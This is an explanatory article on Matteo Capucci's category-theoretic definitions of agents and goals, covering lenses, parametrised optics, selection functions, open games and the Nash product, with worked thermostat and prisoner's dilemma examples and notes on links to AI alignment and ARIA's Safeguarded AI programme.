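# Matteo Capucci's category-theoretic account of agents and goals

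## What is Capucci trying to define, and why does it interest alignment researchers?

Matteo Capucci is a mathematician who works on categorical cybernetics, which studies controlled and goal-seeking systems using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things join together. On a personal homepage, Capucci states the aim as a "principled mathematical description of open complex systems", especially those with agency, such as players in a game, learners and reasoners. An open system exchanges something with its surroundings. Capucci, often with collaborators, tries to define what an agent is and what it means for an agent to have a goal.

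The people who use the word "agent" most have not agreed on what it means. Biologists, cognitive scientists, economists and AI researchers apply it to bacteria, people, corporations and language models, which, as Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) observe in *Pattern, Persist*, have almost nothing in common in material, size or origin. "Goal" is used just as broadly. An engineer will say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, a game theorist that a chess player has the goal of winning, and an economist that a firm has the goal of making a profit. Perhaps these statements share one meaning, but nobody has written it down in a form that the others accept. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls the agent "a slippery concept with no commonly accepted formal definition". The organisers of *Theoretical and Experimental Approaches to Goal-Directed Behavior*,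 a 2024 workshop at the mathematics institute BCAM in Bilbao, likewise saw no established way to study goal-directed behaviour in living and nonliving systems together. In August 2026, the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) still opened by defining its own terms, using "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain kind of internal architecture.

Game theory has an informal definition of an agent. In the 2021 talk *Games with players*, Capucci quotes a textbook by Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, who define a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts in an attempt to bring them about. This works well enough for people, but applying it to a thermostat would first require defining "likes" and "attempt".

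Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, often worry that a system is an agent with the wrong goal. To check whether a given system is an agent and has a goal, they need to know what would make those claims true. If a company connects a language model to a dozen tools and several copies of itself, is the result one agent, several, or none? John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a talk titled *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents*. He had earlier taken a similar talk to a conference on artificial life, hoping to recruit people who study agency in biology. In May 2021 the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley focused on category theory, held a summit on the same need. According to its report *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), many people in AI safety wanted better abstractions for intelligence, agency and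 optimisation, and category theorists had tools for building them.

### Arrows, wiring and a thermostat

A category consists of objects and arrows, each running from one object to another. When one arrow ends where a second begins, a rule joins them into a single arrow, so f : A → B and g : B → C give g ∘ f : A → C. The rule must meet two conditions. Joining three arrows in a row must give the same result whichever pair is joined first, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. Every object must also have an identity arrow, and joining it to another arrow must leave that arrow unchanged.

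Take the heating in a flat. Let the objects be kinds of quantity (valve settings, water temperatures, amounts of heat) and let the arrows be devices that turn one kind into another. The boiler is an arrow from valve settings to water temperatures, and the radiator is an arrow from water temperatures to heat. Joining them end to end gives one arrow from valve settings to heat. This is sequential composition. The flat next door has a boiler and radiator of its own, and the two installations side by side form an arrow from pairs of valve settings to pairs of heat outputs. This is parallel composition, which mathematicians write f ⊗ g. The two operations have to agree with each other:

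(g ∘ f) ⊗ (g′ ∘ f′) = (g ⊗ g′) ∘ (f ⊗ f′)

On the left, a plumber finishes each flat and then considers the two together. On the right, the plumber pairs the boilers, pairs the radiators and connects the pairs, which gives the same building. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, pointed out at the 2021 summit that flow charts, circuit diagrams and chemical reaction networks all fit this pattern, so a result about the pattern holds for each of them. Capucci applies it to games. Chess is the example of sequential composition, since one move follows another. The prisoner's dilemma is the example of parallel composition, since two suspects decide at the same time whether to betray each other.

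So far nothing in the flat regulates the temperature. A thermostat does this by reading the temperature of the room and changing the valve setting. Information now also runs from the room back to the valve, against the direction of the arrows, which is called feedback. Engineers call the thermostat the controller, and they call the boiler, radiator and room together the controlled system. One-way arrows describe this arrangement poorly, so Capucci and co-authors build on lenses, which are two-way processes with a forward pass that produces an output and a backward pass that returns feedback.

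In *Games with players* Capucci divides a game in the same way, into an arena, which models the pattern of interaction, and the agents who make decisions in it. Without the agents, the arena is "only a dynamical system", with fixed behaviour. The agents can vary that behaviour in response to what they observe. In the flat, the arena is the pipes, boiler and room. Replacing the thermostat with one set to 15 degrees, or with a resident who adjusts the valve when cold, changes the goal but not the arena, so a description of the boiler, however detailed, would not reveal the goal.

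Where to make the cut depends on the question. The thermostat controls the boiler, but the resident who turns the dial controls the thermostat, and the landlord may have a rule about the dial. At the end of the same talk, Capucci asks whether stacked layers of control like these would model "hierarchical agency."

### What a compositional definition would have to deliver

A description is compositional when one can compute the whole from its parts and how they are connected. This is easy for heat output but much harder for agency.

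In a 2022 talk, *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci sorts the demands into two groups. The first concerns what a cybernetic system is: what it consists of, what its interface is, and how it interacts with other such systems. The second concerns what it does: what an observer can see, how observations of the parts relate to observations of the whole, and when two systems are interchangeable to an observer. A definition of "agent" that met only the first group of demands would describe a system's structure but not its behaviour, while one that met only the second would give no way to predict what happens when two systems are connected.

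Unlike a boiler, an agent is also spread across many separate decisions. An arena can be defined piece by piece because it is, in Capucci's words, "just information plumbing". But the person who makes the first move in a chess game also makes the twentieth, and judges both by the same result. Defining agents move by move would split one player into forty or so small agents. The theory therefore needs a way to assign distant decisions to the same agent.

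Another question is whether a firm, which consists of people with goals, has a goal of its own, and how that goal depends on theirs. On the homepage, Capucci observes that a combination of game-theoretic agents looks different from any of its members, because a game deprives each player of information about the consequences of their own actions. The more players there are, the harder it becomes for them to reach outcomes that would benefit them all. A rule for combining the members' goals therefore has to account for what each member can see and affect, which simply pooling the goals would not do.

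Capucci's 2021 slides suggest that agency comes in degrees, so the definition may not need to sort systems into agents and non-agents. An agent acts in the arena, observes the result and changes its action, until it reaches an equilibrium. Capucci ranks systems by how much of this loop is non-trivial. A second-order system has non-trivial observation, and the example is a program that learns by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error. Such a learner can observe only what would happen very close to its current settings, whereas a player in classical game theory can compare all the available strategies at once. The ranking is a sketch and gives no threshold at which a mechanism becomes an agent. It does make the thermostat less of a problem, since a simple controller can rank low on the scale without anyone having to decide whether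 it really wants a warm room.

### From Glasgow to Safeguarded AI

Jules Hedges proposed the field's name, "categorical cybernetics", in 2019, after several years of work on compositional game theory, which builds games out of smaller games. Hedges restated the idea in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), describing cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". Hedges adds that it also covers learning and strategic analysis, "with a certain amount of squinting".

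Hedges moved to Glasgow in 2020, and Capucci arrived at the same time to start a doctorate, as Capucci (2023) recalls in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*. Both joined the Mathematically Structured Programming group at the University of Strathclyde, where Bruno Gavranović was already applying category theory to machine learning. Capucci's doctoral studentship ran from October 2020 to October 2024, according to the university's *Matteo Capucci* page, and nLab, a wiki for category theorists, lists Neil Ghani as the supervisor.

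Most of Capucci's account of agents took form within a few months of 2021. *Games with players* dates from April, and Capucci introduced it as largely "the brainchild of a whole group of people". In May, Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel (2021) proposed a framework in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a controller. The controller is gradient descent in one of their examples and a composite of players in another. Two blog posts for a wider readership followed, *Open cybernetics systems I* (2021) in May and *Open cybernetic systems II* (2021), on agency, in June.

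Capucci wrote the homepage while preparing to submit the thesis. It lists categorical game theory, whose goal is "to understand compositionality of agency", as dormant research. The main focus has moved to structural primitives for cybernetics, and one concrete target is an abstract account of good regulators, systems that keep themselves or their surroundings within acceptable limits. Capucci takes no position on AI alignment on the homepage.

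Capucci's work is linked to AI safety through a grant from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by David Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) described the programme's aim at the time as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Baez guesses that the programme uses category theory because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci leads one project, "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A Theory of Specification Languages", worth a little over £120,000, and collaborates on a larger one about quantitative logic for verified machine learning.

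A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, and people write specifications in many different logics. Capucci aims to classify those logics and make them work together. He draws on double categorical systems theory, a general mathematics of systems that David Jaz Myers and others have developed. In this theory, one kind of arrow connects systems and another compares them.

None of this requires a definition of agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theory teams' task is to supply languages for world models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates. A certificate is a quickly checkable argument that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification. For the flat, the specification might be that the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees whenever the temperature outside is above freezing. An engineer can prove this of the thermostat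 without asking whether it is an agent, because a person has already put the goal in the specification. Someone who wants to define agency starts with a system and no specification, and asks whether the system has a goal and what it is.

The two answers can differ. A controller built to minimise the gas bill might satisfy the specification all winter, while one that aims at exactly the right temperature might fail because the boiler is too small. Baez made much the same distinction in March 2026 in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a thread started by a user called Moby-Dick on a discussion server for category theorists. Baez wrote that the programme is about telling an AI exactly what to do and checking that it does it, and is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". Both the programme and alignment research still need to describe a controller and its environment as parts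 of one whole.

The programme has since narrowed. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a November 2025 post on the Azimuth blog, Baez reported that Dalrymple had removed most of the theory teams from the main project. Capucci remained closely involved and was expected to help write a 300-page account of the whole system, due by September 2026. ARIA has also changed the programme's aim, and now wants fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

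### Contact with alignment audiences

There is no public record of Capucci speaking at an alignment conference. In March 2025, Capucci spoke in the Topos Institute's *Topos Colloquium* about behaviour in double categorical systems theory. The institute's *Oxford Seminar* programme lists three more appearances that year, in June, November and December, without titles.

Co-authors have presented related ideas to these audiences instead. Manuel Baltieri, who studies artificial life and control theory, presented *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)* (2023) at the Japan AI Alignment Conference. In April 2024, at a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries between agents and their surroundings, Nathaniel Virgo spoke about the good regulator theorem, a classic claim that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. A participant describes in Topos Institute's *Ontological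 Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) how a small group spent that afternoon going back over Virgo's key words and symbols one at a time. According to Manifund, a site for charitable grants, the organisers later spent $3,000 of leftover money to bring Baltieri from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment.

The most direct sign of interest in Capucci's own work is Jonty Male's reply of 5 March 2026 in the thread where Baez described the ARIA programme. Male wrote that researchers in agent foundations, who look for the right definitions of terms such as "agent", were making increasing use of category theory. Male linked to a paper on the internal model principle by Baltieri, Martin Biehl, Capucci and Virgo as one of those under discussion "at the current conference". Male did not name the conference, but it was very probably the five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University that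 began on 2 March, for which Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* gives an expected attendance of about 35.

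## How does the mathematics represent an agent and its goal?

In *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci and colleagues build an agent from simpler parts. They start with two-way processes, add a port through which something outside can steer them, and then describe what does the steering.

### Lenses and the parameter port

A lens consists of two functions. Write X for the possible inputs, Y for the possible outputs, and X′ and Y′ for the kinds of feedback that can come back about each. A lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) is then a pair

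get : X → Y
put : X × Y′ → X′

The forward map, get, turns an input into an output. The backward map, put, turns feedback about the output into feedback about the input. It also needs the original input, because the same feedback about the output can mean different things for different inputs. For example, if a room is two degrees too cold, how much of the error comes from the boiler depends on how hot the water was.

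Lenses join end to end. Suppose a second lens runs from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′). Going forward, the composite applies the first get and then the second. Feedback travels the other way:

put(x, z′) = put₁(x, put₂(get₁(x), z′))

The second lens processes the feedback z′ first, using the intermediate value get₁(x), and passes its result to the first lens. An optic generalises a lens by letting the two passes share any hidden memory M, so the forward map is X → M ⊗ Y and the backward map is M ⊗ Y′ → X′. For ordinary sets and functions, optics and lenses coincide.

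A parametrised lens has one more pair of wires. An agent sends in a parameter from a set P and gets back feedback from a set R. Formally it is a lens from (P × X, R × X′) to (Y, Y′), which gives

get : P × X → Y
put : P × X × Y′ → R × X′

In the usual diagrams, ordinary wires run horizontally and parameter wires run vertically. The horizontal part is the arena. Capucci's slogan for the picture is "Agents live in the parametrization direction."

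In the flat, let P be {off, on}, let X be the room's current temperature, and let Y be its temperature in half an hour. Suppose "off" leaves the temperature unchanged and "on" raises it by four degrees. The valve setting, previously an ordinary input to the boiler, now has its own port.

When two parametrised lenses are connected in sequence, the composite keeps both sets of parameters. If the first has parameters (P₁, R₁) and the second (P₂, R₂), the composite has (P₁ × P₂, R₁ × R₂). For example, a boiler with a dial connected to a radiator with a knob forms a system with both a dial and a knob. In the backward direction, the radiator splits the feedback it receives into a part for whoever turns the knob and a part for the boiler. Placing two systems side by side pairs their parameters in the same way. A neural network with twenty layers is therefore a composite with twenty sets of weights,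 and the definition of composition needs no separate rule to keep track of them.

### Changing who holds the controls

A reparametrisation is a lens attached to the parameter port. If it runs from (Q, S) to (P, R), the agent now chooses from Q, the forward map translates the choice into P, and the backward map translates the feedback from R into S. The arena doesn't change. For example, a manufacturer reparametrises the boiler by replacing a valve that has a hundred positions with a two-way switch.

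Reparametrisation can also combine two controls into one. Suppose two radiators have a knob each, so that the parameter is a pair of settings. Putting the copying map p ↦ (p, p) in front lets a single knob set both. Capucci and colleagues use this on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator scores images for realism. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once scoring fake images and once scoring real ones. Taken literally, the diagram shows two discriminators with separate weights. Copying one set of weights into both places makes them a single network, and the backward pass adds the corrections from the two places. Machine learning researchers call this weight tying. The theory uses the same method to assign a chess player's first and twentieth moves to the same player, which the move-by-move description could not do.

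### The missing feedback, and selection functions

The thermostat can now set a parameter and receive a reading, but nothing in the diagram connects the reading to the next setting. A thermostat that measured the temperature and ignored it would fit the same diagram. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that parametrised optics lack a feedback mechanism and that feedback is central to cybernetics.

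They fill it in two ways. In machine learning one can write down the rule that updates the parameters. Game theory usually has no such rule, because game theorists assume that players consider every option, including the ones they will not take, and choose perfectly. So for games the authors leave out the process of adjustment and specify where it would stop. They do this with a selection function, which has the type

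ε : (P → R) → 𝒫(P)

where 𝒫(P) is the collection of all subsets of P. The input is a function k that assigns a consequence in R to every option in P. The output is the set of options that the agent finds acceptable, given those consequences.

The function k comes from the arena. Fixing the process's starting state and how the outside world responds to its output closes both horizontal ends, leaving only the parameter port open. The result is a function from P to R, which represents the entire rest of the world from the agent's side.

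*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an "open game with agency" as a parametrised lens, the arena, together with a selection function on its parameters. The standard example of a selection function is argmax, which returns the set of options with the highest value, since several may tie. In Capucci's 2021 slides, an eater is indifferent to broccoli and equally happy with strawberries and cherries, so argmax returns both fruits. An older kind of selection function is better behaved mathematically, but it returns exactly one option, so it would have to choose between the two fruits.

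As an invented example, suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 17°C. Switching the heating off leaves the room at 17°C, and switching it on brings it to 21°C, so k(off) = 17 and k(on) = 21. The selection function ε returns the option whose resulting temperature is closer to the target. The distances are 3 for off and 1 for on, so ε(k) = {on}. If the thermostat is set to 15°C instead, k stays the same, but the distances become 2 and 6, and the selection function returns {off}.

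An ordinary thermostat works differently from this selection function. It makes no predictions, but compares the current reading with the target and calls for heat if the room is too cold. At 17°C the two agree. At 19°C, heating would overshoot to 23°C, which is 3 degrees from the target, while doing nothing would leave the room 1 degree away, so the selection function returns "off" but the ordinary thermostat switches on. A second selection function of the same type matches the ordinary thermostat in this arena by returning {on} whenever k(off) is below 20 and {off} otherwise.

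The rule that always returns {on}, whatever k is, also counts as a selection function, and it describes a jammed switch. A "goal" in this sense need not involve maximising anything or even depend on consequences. That flexibility is useful to a modeller, since real agents often settle for something good enough, but it means that having a selection function is no evidence that a system wants anything.

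The target of 20 can go in either the selection function or the arena. In the example, the arena returns a temperature and the selection function contains the target. The target could instead be part of the arena, with the backward pass returning the cost and the selection function simply minimising it. The two descriptions accept the same actions, and a reparametrisation whose backward map sends a temperature t to |t − 20| converts one into the other. Capucci and colleagues make the corresponding point about a game. They note that a modeller can alter the arena and keep the selection function simple, or keep the arena and alter the selection function, and they call the results equivalent but not the same.

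### Learners in the same form

A program that learns by gradient descent has an explicit update rule, and the rule is itself a lens. Its forward map passes the parameter through unchanged. Its backward map is

(p, ∇p) ↦ p − α∇p

where ∇p is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. Attach this lens to the parameter port and the port no longer gives back a gradient. It gives back a new parameter, ready to go in again.

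For example, a program could have a single weight p and predict y = p × x. For the input x = 2, the right answer is 10, and the error is ½(y − 10)². The weight starts at 3.

1. The forward pass gives a prediction of 6.
2. The feedback on the output is 6 − 10 = −4.
3. The backward pass multiplies this by the stored input, giving a gradient of −8 for the weight.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8.

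The next round gives 4.28, and the weight closes in on 5, where the prediction is correct and the gradient is zero.

This process has no built-in selection function, but Capucci writes that a learner "produces its own selection function as a fixpoint". The acceptable parameters are the ones that the update leaves unchanged, which in the example form the set {5}. This condition does not exactly match the goal of making the error small. If the error had two minima with a maximum between them, the gradient would also be zero at the maximum, so the fixpoint condition would accept all three points.

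A learner's goal can also be reversed without changing the network. In the adversarial example, the generator descends the gradient of the discriminator's score while the discriminator ascends it. Both use the same training signal, but a minus sign in the lens on the parameter port puts them in conflict.

In their conference slides, Capucci and colleagues draw four kinds of system in this form:

| System | What the controller sets | What comes back to it | What closes the arena |
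|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | parameters | gradient on the parameters | training data and a loss function |
| Game | strategies | individual payoffs | a prior and a payoff function |
| Variational inference (approximate probabilistic reasoning) | parameters | errors | a prior and data |
| Reinforcement learning | policies | value of the policy | the environment |

The paper's "central claim" is that parametrised optics are the right setting for cybernetic processes. No theorem could prove this, and the support for it is that familiar cases fit. The paper works through two of them, neural networks and games.

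### Controllers and plants

Capucci and the mathematician David Jaz Myers later gave a single definition that covers both players and learners. Their paper *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (2023) describes cybernetic systems as "plants coupled to a controller", where "plant" is another engineering word for the controlled system.

The modeller now supplies three things: a category of plant processes, a category of control processes that can act on them, and a list of the control systems that may sit at each control port. If the processes are lenses between sets and the control systems are selection functions, the result is open games. If the processes are smooth functions and the control systems are linear rules for turning a gradient into a direction of movement, such as multiplying by −α, the result is gradient-based learners. A selection function is one kind of control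 system, and the modeller can use other kinds in its place.

The 2021 construction also lacked a way to compare controlled processes, as Capucci and Myers point out, though it gave rules for composing them. They fix this with a triple category, which has arrows in three directions: one for ordinary processes, one for controllable processes and one for comparisons.

Comparison maps can describe a system's behaviour. A map from a system with a single, unchanging state into a larger system must send that state to one that also never changes, so finding these maps means finding the states where the larger system stays fixed. Capucci and Myers recover the equilibria of games in this way. If the starting system is a clock that ticks at a constant rate, the maps out of it are trajectories of the larger system. For the flat, each trajectory would be a complete history of the room's temperature and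 the heating controls.

In the 2023 slides, the available controllers can also depend on what they control, whereas the 2021 paper used the same collection of parameters throughout. *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products* (2024) develops the general theory of such arrangements. Capucci's doctoral thesis, where one would expect a settled version of this work, does not appear to be public, and in March 2026 nLab still described Capucci as completing the doctorate. Another Strathclyde thesis, *Markov fibrations* (2026), treats the parameter construction in detail and extends optics to processes that involve chance.

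### Is the agent in the system or in the model?

Capucci and colleagues remark in a footnote that agency belongs to a model, and that the thing modelled does not have it in its own right. The mathematics supports this, because every parametrised process is an ordinary process with one of its inputs drawn at the top of the box. The function that maps the inputs "on" and 17 to the output 21 is the same whether an engineer treats the switch as one more input or as somebody's choice.

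One advantage of this approach is that a modeller can treat a thermostat as a controller without first finding a desire inside it. Another is that the modeller can move the boundary between controller and controlled, as with the thermostat and the resident who turns its dial. In his 2022 talk, Capucci builds this into the mathematical structure. One dimension ignores the distinction between controller and controlled, a second marks it, and higher dimensions represent deeper layers of control.

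This leaves open which systems are agents. A system counts as an agent if one draws it as an agent, which is little help to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a trained network is pursuing something. In the standard drawing of a learner, the controller is gradient descent and the network is part of the arena. Someone who suspects that the trained network has a goal of its own needs a different drawing, with the weights frozen and the network's actions at the parameter port. The formalism allows both drawings and gives no reason to prefer either. The paper does not offer a test for agents, so this is a limit on its scope rather than an error, but it is a serious limit for anyone reading it with the alignment question in mind.

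Cartesian frames, which the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, leave the same question open. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function A × E → W that gives the world resulting from each combination. The forward map of a parametrised lens, P × X → Y, has the same form. One world admits many frames, and Garrabrant's definition does not identify any of them as the true division into agent and environment. A frame also describes what an agent could bring about without specifying a goal, so it has no counterpart to the selection function.

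Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) go further in *Discovering Agents* by defining agents causally. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world, and they derive an algorithm for discovering agents from data. They criticise modellers for often assuming a causal model without much justification, since the resulting mistakes can spoil a safety analysis. The same criticism applies to a parameter port drawn by hand.

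In the notation above, their causal test amounts roughly to changing k and checking whether the choice changes. If the flat is rewired so that "on" cools the room by four degrees, the selection function that minimises distance from 20 compares 17 for "off" with 13 for "on" and switches to "off", so it adapts. The jammed switch and the ordinary thermostat also have selection functions, but neither adapts. The thermostat turns the cooling on because the room is too cold, and keeps it on as the room gets colder.

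Even then, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on when the rewiring happens. An engineer who knew about it in advance would have built the device the other way round. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can adapt its policy to from changes that come too late, and they propose measuring adaptation over several timescales, up to the evolutionary. They treat agency as a matter of degree, so a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat.

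The causal account still depends partly on the modeller. Its tests need the right variables and experiments, and its criteria for identifying decisions and goals are necessary and sufficient only if the agents are ideal game-theoretic players. MacDermott and colleagues also say in a footnote that agency is relative to the "frame" that the model's variables define, which is close to what Capucci and colleagues say in a footnote of their own. The accounts differ because, once someone has chosen the variables, the causal account lets an experiment show that a supposed decision is not one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his grass because it makes the grass green. The experiment is to replace the grass with a variety that needs less water and see whether he waters it less. The example also shows how agency is relative to the frame. If his sprinkler breaks, he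 has no agency in a model whose only decision is whether to water, although he may still be free to walk around the garden.

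## What happens to goals when agents are combined?

Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium as a standard way to describe what several agents with different goals will do. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn introduced open games in *Compositional game theory* (2016) to compute these equilibria piece by piece. An open game leaves its surroundings unspecified so that other games can supply them.

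The early open games had no players. Each one consisted of an arena and a rule that listed the equilibria for every possible context, and nothing recorded which decisions belonged to the same person. The theory therefore tested decisions one at a time, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose the resident of a cold flat has to switch on the boiler and open the radiator valve. Doing both is worth 2, doing neither is worth 0, and doing only one is worth −1. If the resident is doing neither, changing one decision alone lowers the payoff to −1, so doing neither counts as an equilibrium. But a resident who controls both decisions would change both. In the 2021 slides, Capucci puts this correction first among the benefits of adding players.

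### Assigning decisions to players

Capucci, Ghani, Jérémy Ledent and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg added the players in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*. Each player has a set of strategies, a channel for rewards and a selection function, the rule that serves as the player's goal. A strategy covers every situation in which the player might have to move, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Otherwise nobody could work out what would have happened if the player had moved differently.

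Joining two arenas produces a composite with the players of both. If the opening and the endgame of a chess match are separate arenas, the composite has four players, a White and a Black from each. A reparametrisation called regrouping then merges the two Whites into one player and the two Blacks into another, so White can change its opening and endgame strategies at once.

Sometimes a player has to make the same decision in two situations because the player cannot tell them apart. Suppose the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma are Ana and Ben. One can draw the game as a tree in which Ana moves first and Ben then moves at one of two points, depending on what Ana did. The tree gives Ben four strategies, including "do whatever Ana did", which he cannot follow without seeing Ana's move. Capucci and colleagues remove this strategy with the same copying map that lets one knob set two radiators,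 so Ben makes a single choice for both points.

They prove that this method translates any finite game tree, with or without hidden information, into an open game with exactly the same Nash equilibria. The earlier proof in Hedges's thesis, for trees without hidden information, took eight pages. The result for trees with hidden information was new.

### The Nash product and the prisoner's dilemma

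Let Ana choose from a set P and Ben from a set Q, with selection functions ε and η. The arena supplies a function k that assigns consequences to every pair of choices, k₁(p, q) for Ana and k₂(p, q) for Ben. The Nash product combines the two goals:

(ε ⊠ η)(k) = {(p, q) : p ∈ ε(k₁(–, q)) and q ∈ η(k₂(p, –))}

The dash marks the choice that varies. A pair (p, q) is acceptable if Ana accepts p when Ben's choice is fixed at q, and Ben accepts q when Ana's is fixed at p. When every player maximises a payoff, the Nash product gives exactly the Nash equilibria, hence its name.

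Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent (C) or betray the other (D). They get 3 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In (C, C), Ben plays C, so Ana would get 3 for C and 5 for D. Argmax returns {D}, so her choice of C fails the test. In (D, D), Ben plays D, so Ana would get 0 for C and 1 for D. Argmax again returns {D}, so her choice of D passes. The same holds for Ben.

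| Ana, Ben | Payoffs | Can anyone gain by switching alone? | Nash product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | Yes, either suspect (3 to 5) | rejects | 6 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | Yes, Ana (0 to 1) | rejects | 5 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | Yes, Ben (0 to 1) | rejects | 5 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | No | accepts | 2 |

A single controller could instead make both decisions. Regrouping turns Ana and Ben into one player with four options, and another reparametrisation adds the two payoffs before the player receives them. Capucci and colleagues suggest the same two steps for modelling a coalition that shares its profits. With argmax as its selection function, the controller picks (C, C), for a total payoff of 6.

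This example illustrates why two agents together need not form one agent of the same kind. Ana and Ben each maximise a payoff, but no fixed ranking of payoff pairs explains what they do together. In the dilemma they end up with (1, 1) although (3, 3) was available, so the ranking would have to put (1, 1) higher. But if Ben has only one option and Ana chooses between (3, 3) and (1, 1), the Nash product selects (3, 3), so the ranking would have to put (3, 3) higher. The pair still has a selection function, the Nash product, but this is a weak condition, since even a jammed switch has a selection function.

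Adding the payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff matters as much to Ana as to Ben. A controller that served only Ana would pick (D, C), for a payoff of 5. Capucci and colleagues also describe players choosing by majority vote which arena to enter. If there is no majority, the players go to a default arena, which might penalise everyone. The modeller has to supply the rule each time, because preferences in this form "are not compositional". Capucci and colleagues therefore recommend building the whole arena first and attaching the selection functions last. They leave open why a rule like argmax fits so many different arenas in apparently the same way. An answer might allow whole games, including their goals, to compose as freely as arenas do.

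### Moving the what-if reasoning inside the game

Capucci (2023) points out in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* that open games with agency have no agents by the 2021 definition, which Capucci and co-authors gave in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*. That definition requires an agent to be a process attached to the parameter port, as gradient descent is, but the selection function stood outside the game and acted only on the finished arena.

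In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes what happens in the world of the story, such as a film's dialogue but not its voiceover. Capucci wanted to make the players' what-if reasoning part of the game in the same sense, which took two changes. First, the backward pass now carries the entire payoff function, including the results of choices nobody made, instead of a single payoff. Second, each selection function becomes the backward half of a lens on the parameter port. It takes the player's current strategy and payoff function and returns a set of strategies to move to.

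Suppose Ana and Ben are both staying silent.

1. The forward pass gives the outcome (C, C).
2. The surroundings send back the whole payoff table.
3. The arena cuts the table down for each player. Ana receives "3 for C, 5 for D", the payoffs available while Ben stays silent, and Ben receives the same.
4. Each selection function returns {D}, so the game returns {(D, D)}.

The current pair is not in that set, so the players have a reason to change strategies. At (D, D), each player receives "0 for C, 1 for D" and the game again returns {(D, D)}, which contains the current pair. Capucci proves that, in general, a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the game returns a set that includes it. An equilibrium is then a resting point of the game's dynamics, much as a fully trained weight is a resting point of gradient descent.

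Capucci prefers a version in which the players receive regrets, meaning how much each option would gain over the current choice. At (C, C) the regrets are 0 for C and 2 for D. This makes games more like learning, where the feedback also concerns changes from the current position.

### Why players combine differently from learners

The new games work in almost the same way as backpropagation, which carries error information backwards through a neural network. In both cases, the forward pass determines how the feedback travels back. A last step then turns the feedback into a direction of movement for a learner or a set of preferred strategies for a player.

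Capucci traces the distinctive behaviour of non-cooperative games to the functor that adds feedback to a process. A functor is a map between categories that respects composition, and this one is strong monoidal for gradients but only lax monoidal for payoff functions. When it is strong monoidal, feedback about a pair of choices can be converted into separate feedback about each choice, and back, without losing information. A lax monoidal functor only guarantees a conversion in one direction, which may have no inverse.

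The gradient for two weights is a list of two numbers, one per weight, so splitting it loses nothing. If two halves of a network share an error and each follows its own part of the gradient, together they take exactly the step that the whole network would take. A payoff function u loses information when one splits it. Capucci calls the conversion the "Nashator":

u ↦ (u(–, q), u(p, –))

At (D, D), Ana's part covers (C, D) and (D, D), and Ben's covers (D, C) and (D, D). Only (C, C) is missing from both, and it would make them both better off. With more players, the parts miss more of the outcomes. Ten players with two options each have 1,024 possible outcomes, and their ten parts together cover 11.

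Capucci concludes that the lax structure shapes these games "by hiding 'cooperative' information". This information is missing from the feedback that each selection function uses. The players themselves may have it, so the wording could mislead. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, both suspects know the full payoff table and still betray each other, because each controls only their own choice.

Learning systems can be lax too. Capucci observes that Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar's method for training adversarial networks amounts to a lax way of combining gradients, and that its learners behave as if they were competing.

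The Nashator also makes it easier to break up a coalition than to form one. Applying it to a coalition's joint payoff function produces two separate players, without any further decision by the modeller. In the conference slides *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, on the same work, Capucci (2022) describes the laxness as the difference between "two players competing and two players together". Forming a coalition is not automatic, because its members first have to agree on how to divide the payoffs.

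### Emergence

On his homepage, Capucci treats such effects as part of the wider subject of emergence. A property of a system is emergent if it belongs to none of the parts and arises from the way they fit together. To compute the behaviour of the whole, one then needs to know how the parts are connected as well as how each part behaves. For example, suppose two road networks meet at a border. A trip from a northern town to a southern one may have to cross the border three times to get round a lake. Listing the routes inside each network and joining them once at the border would miss this trip.

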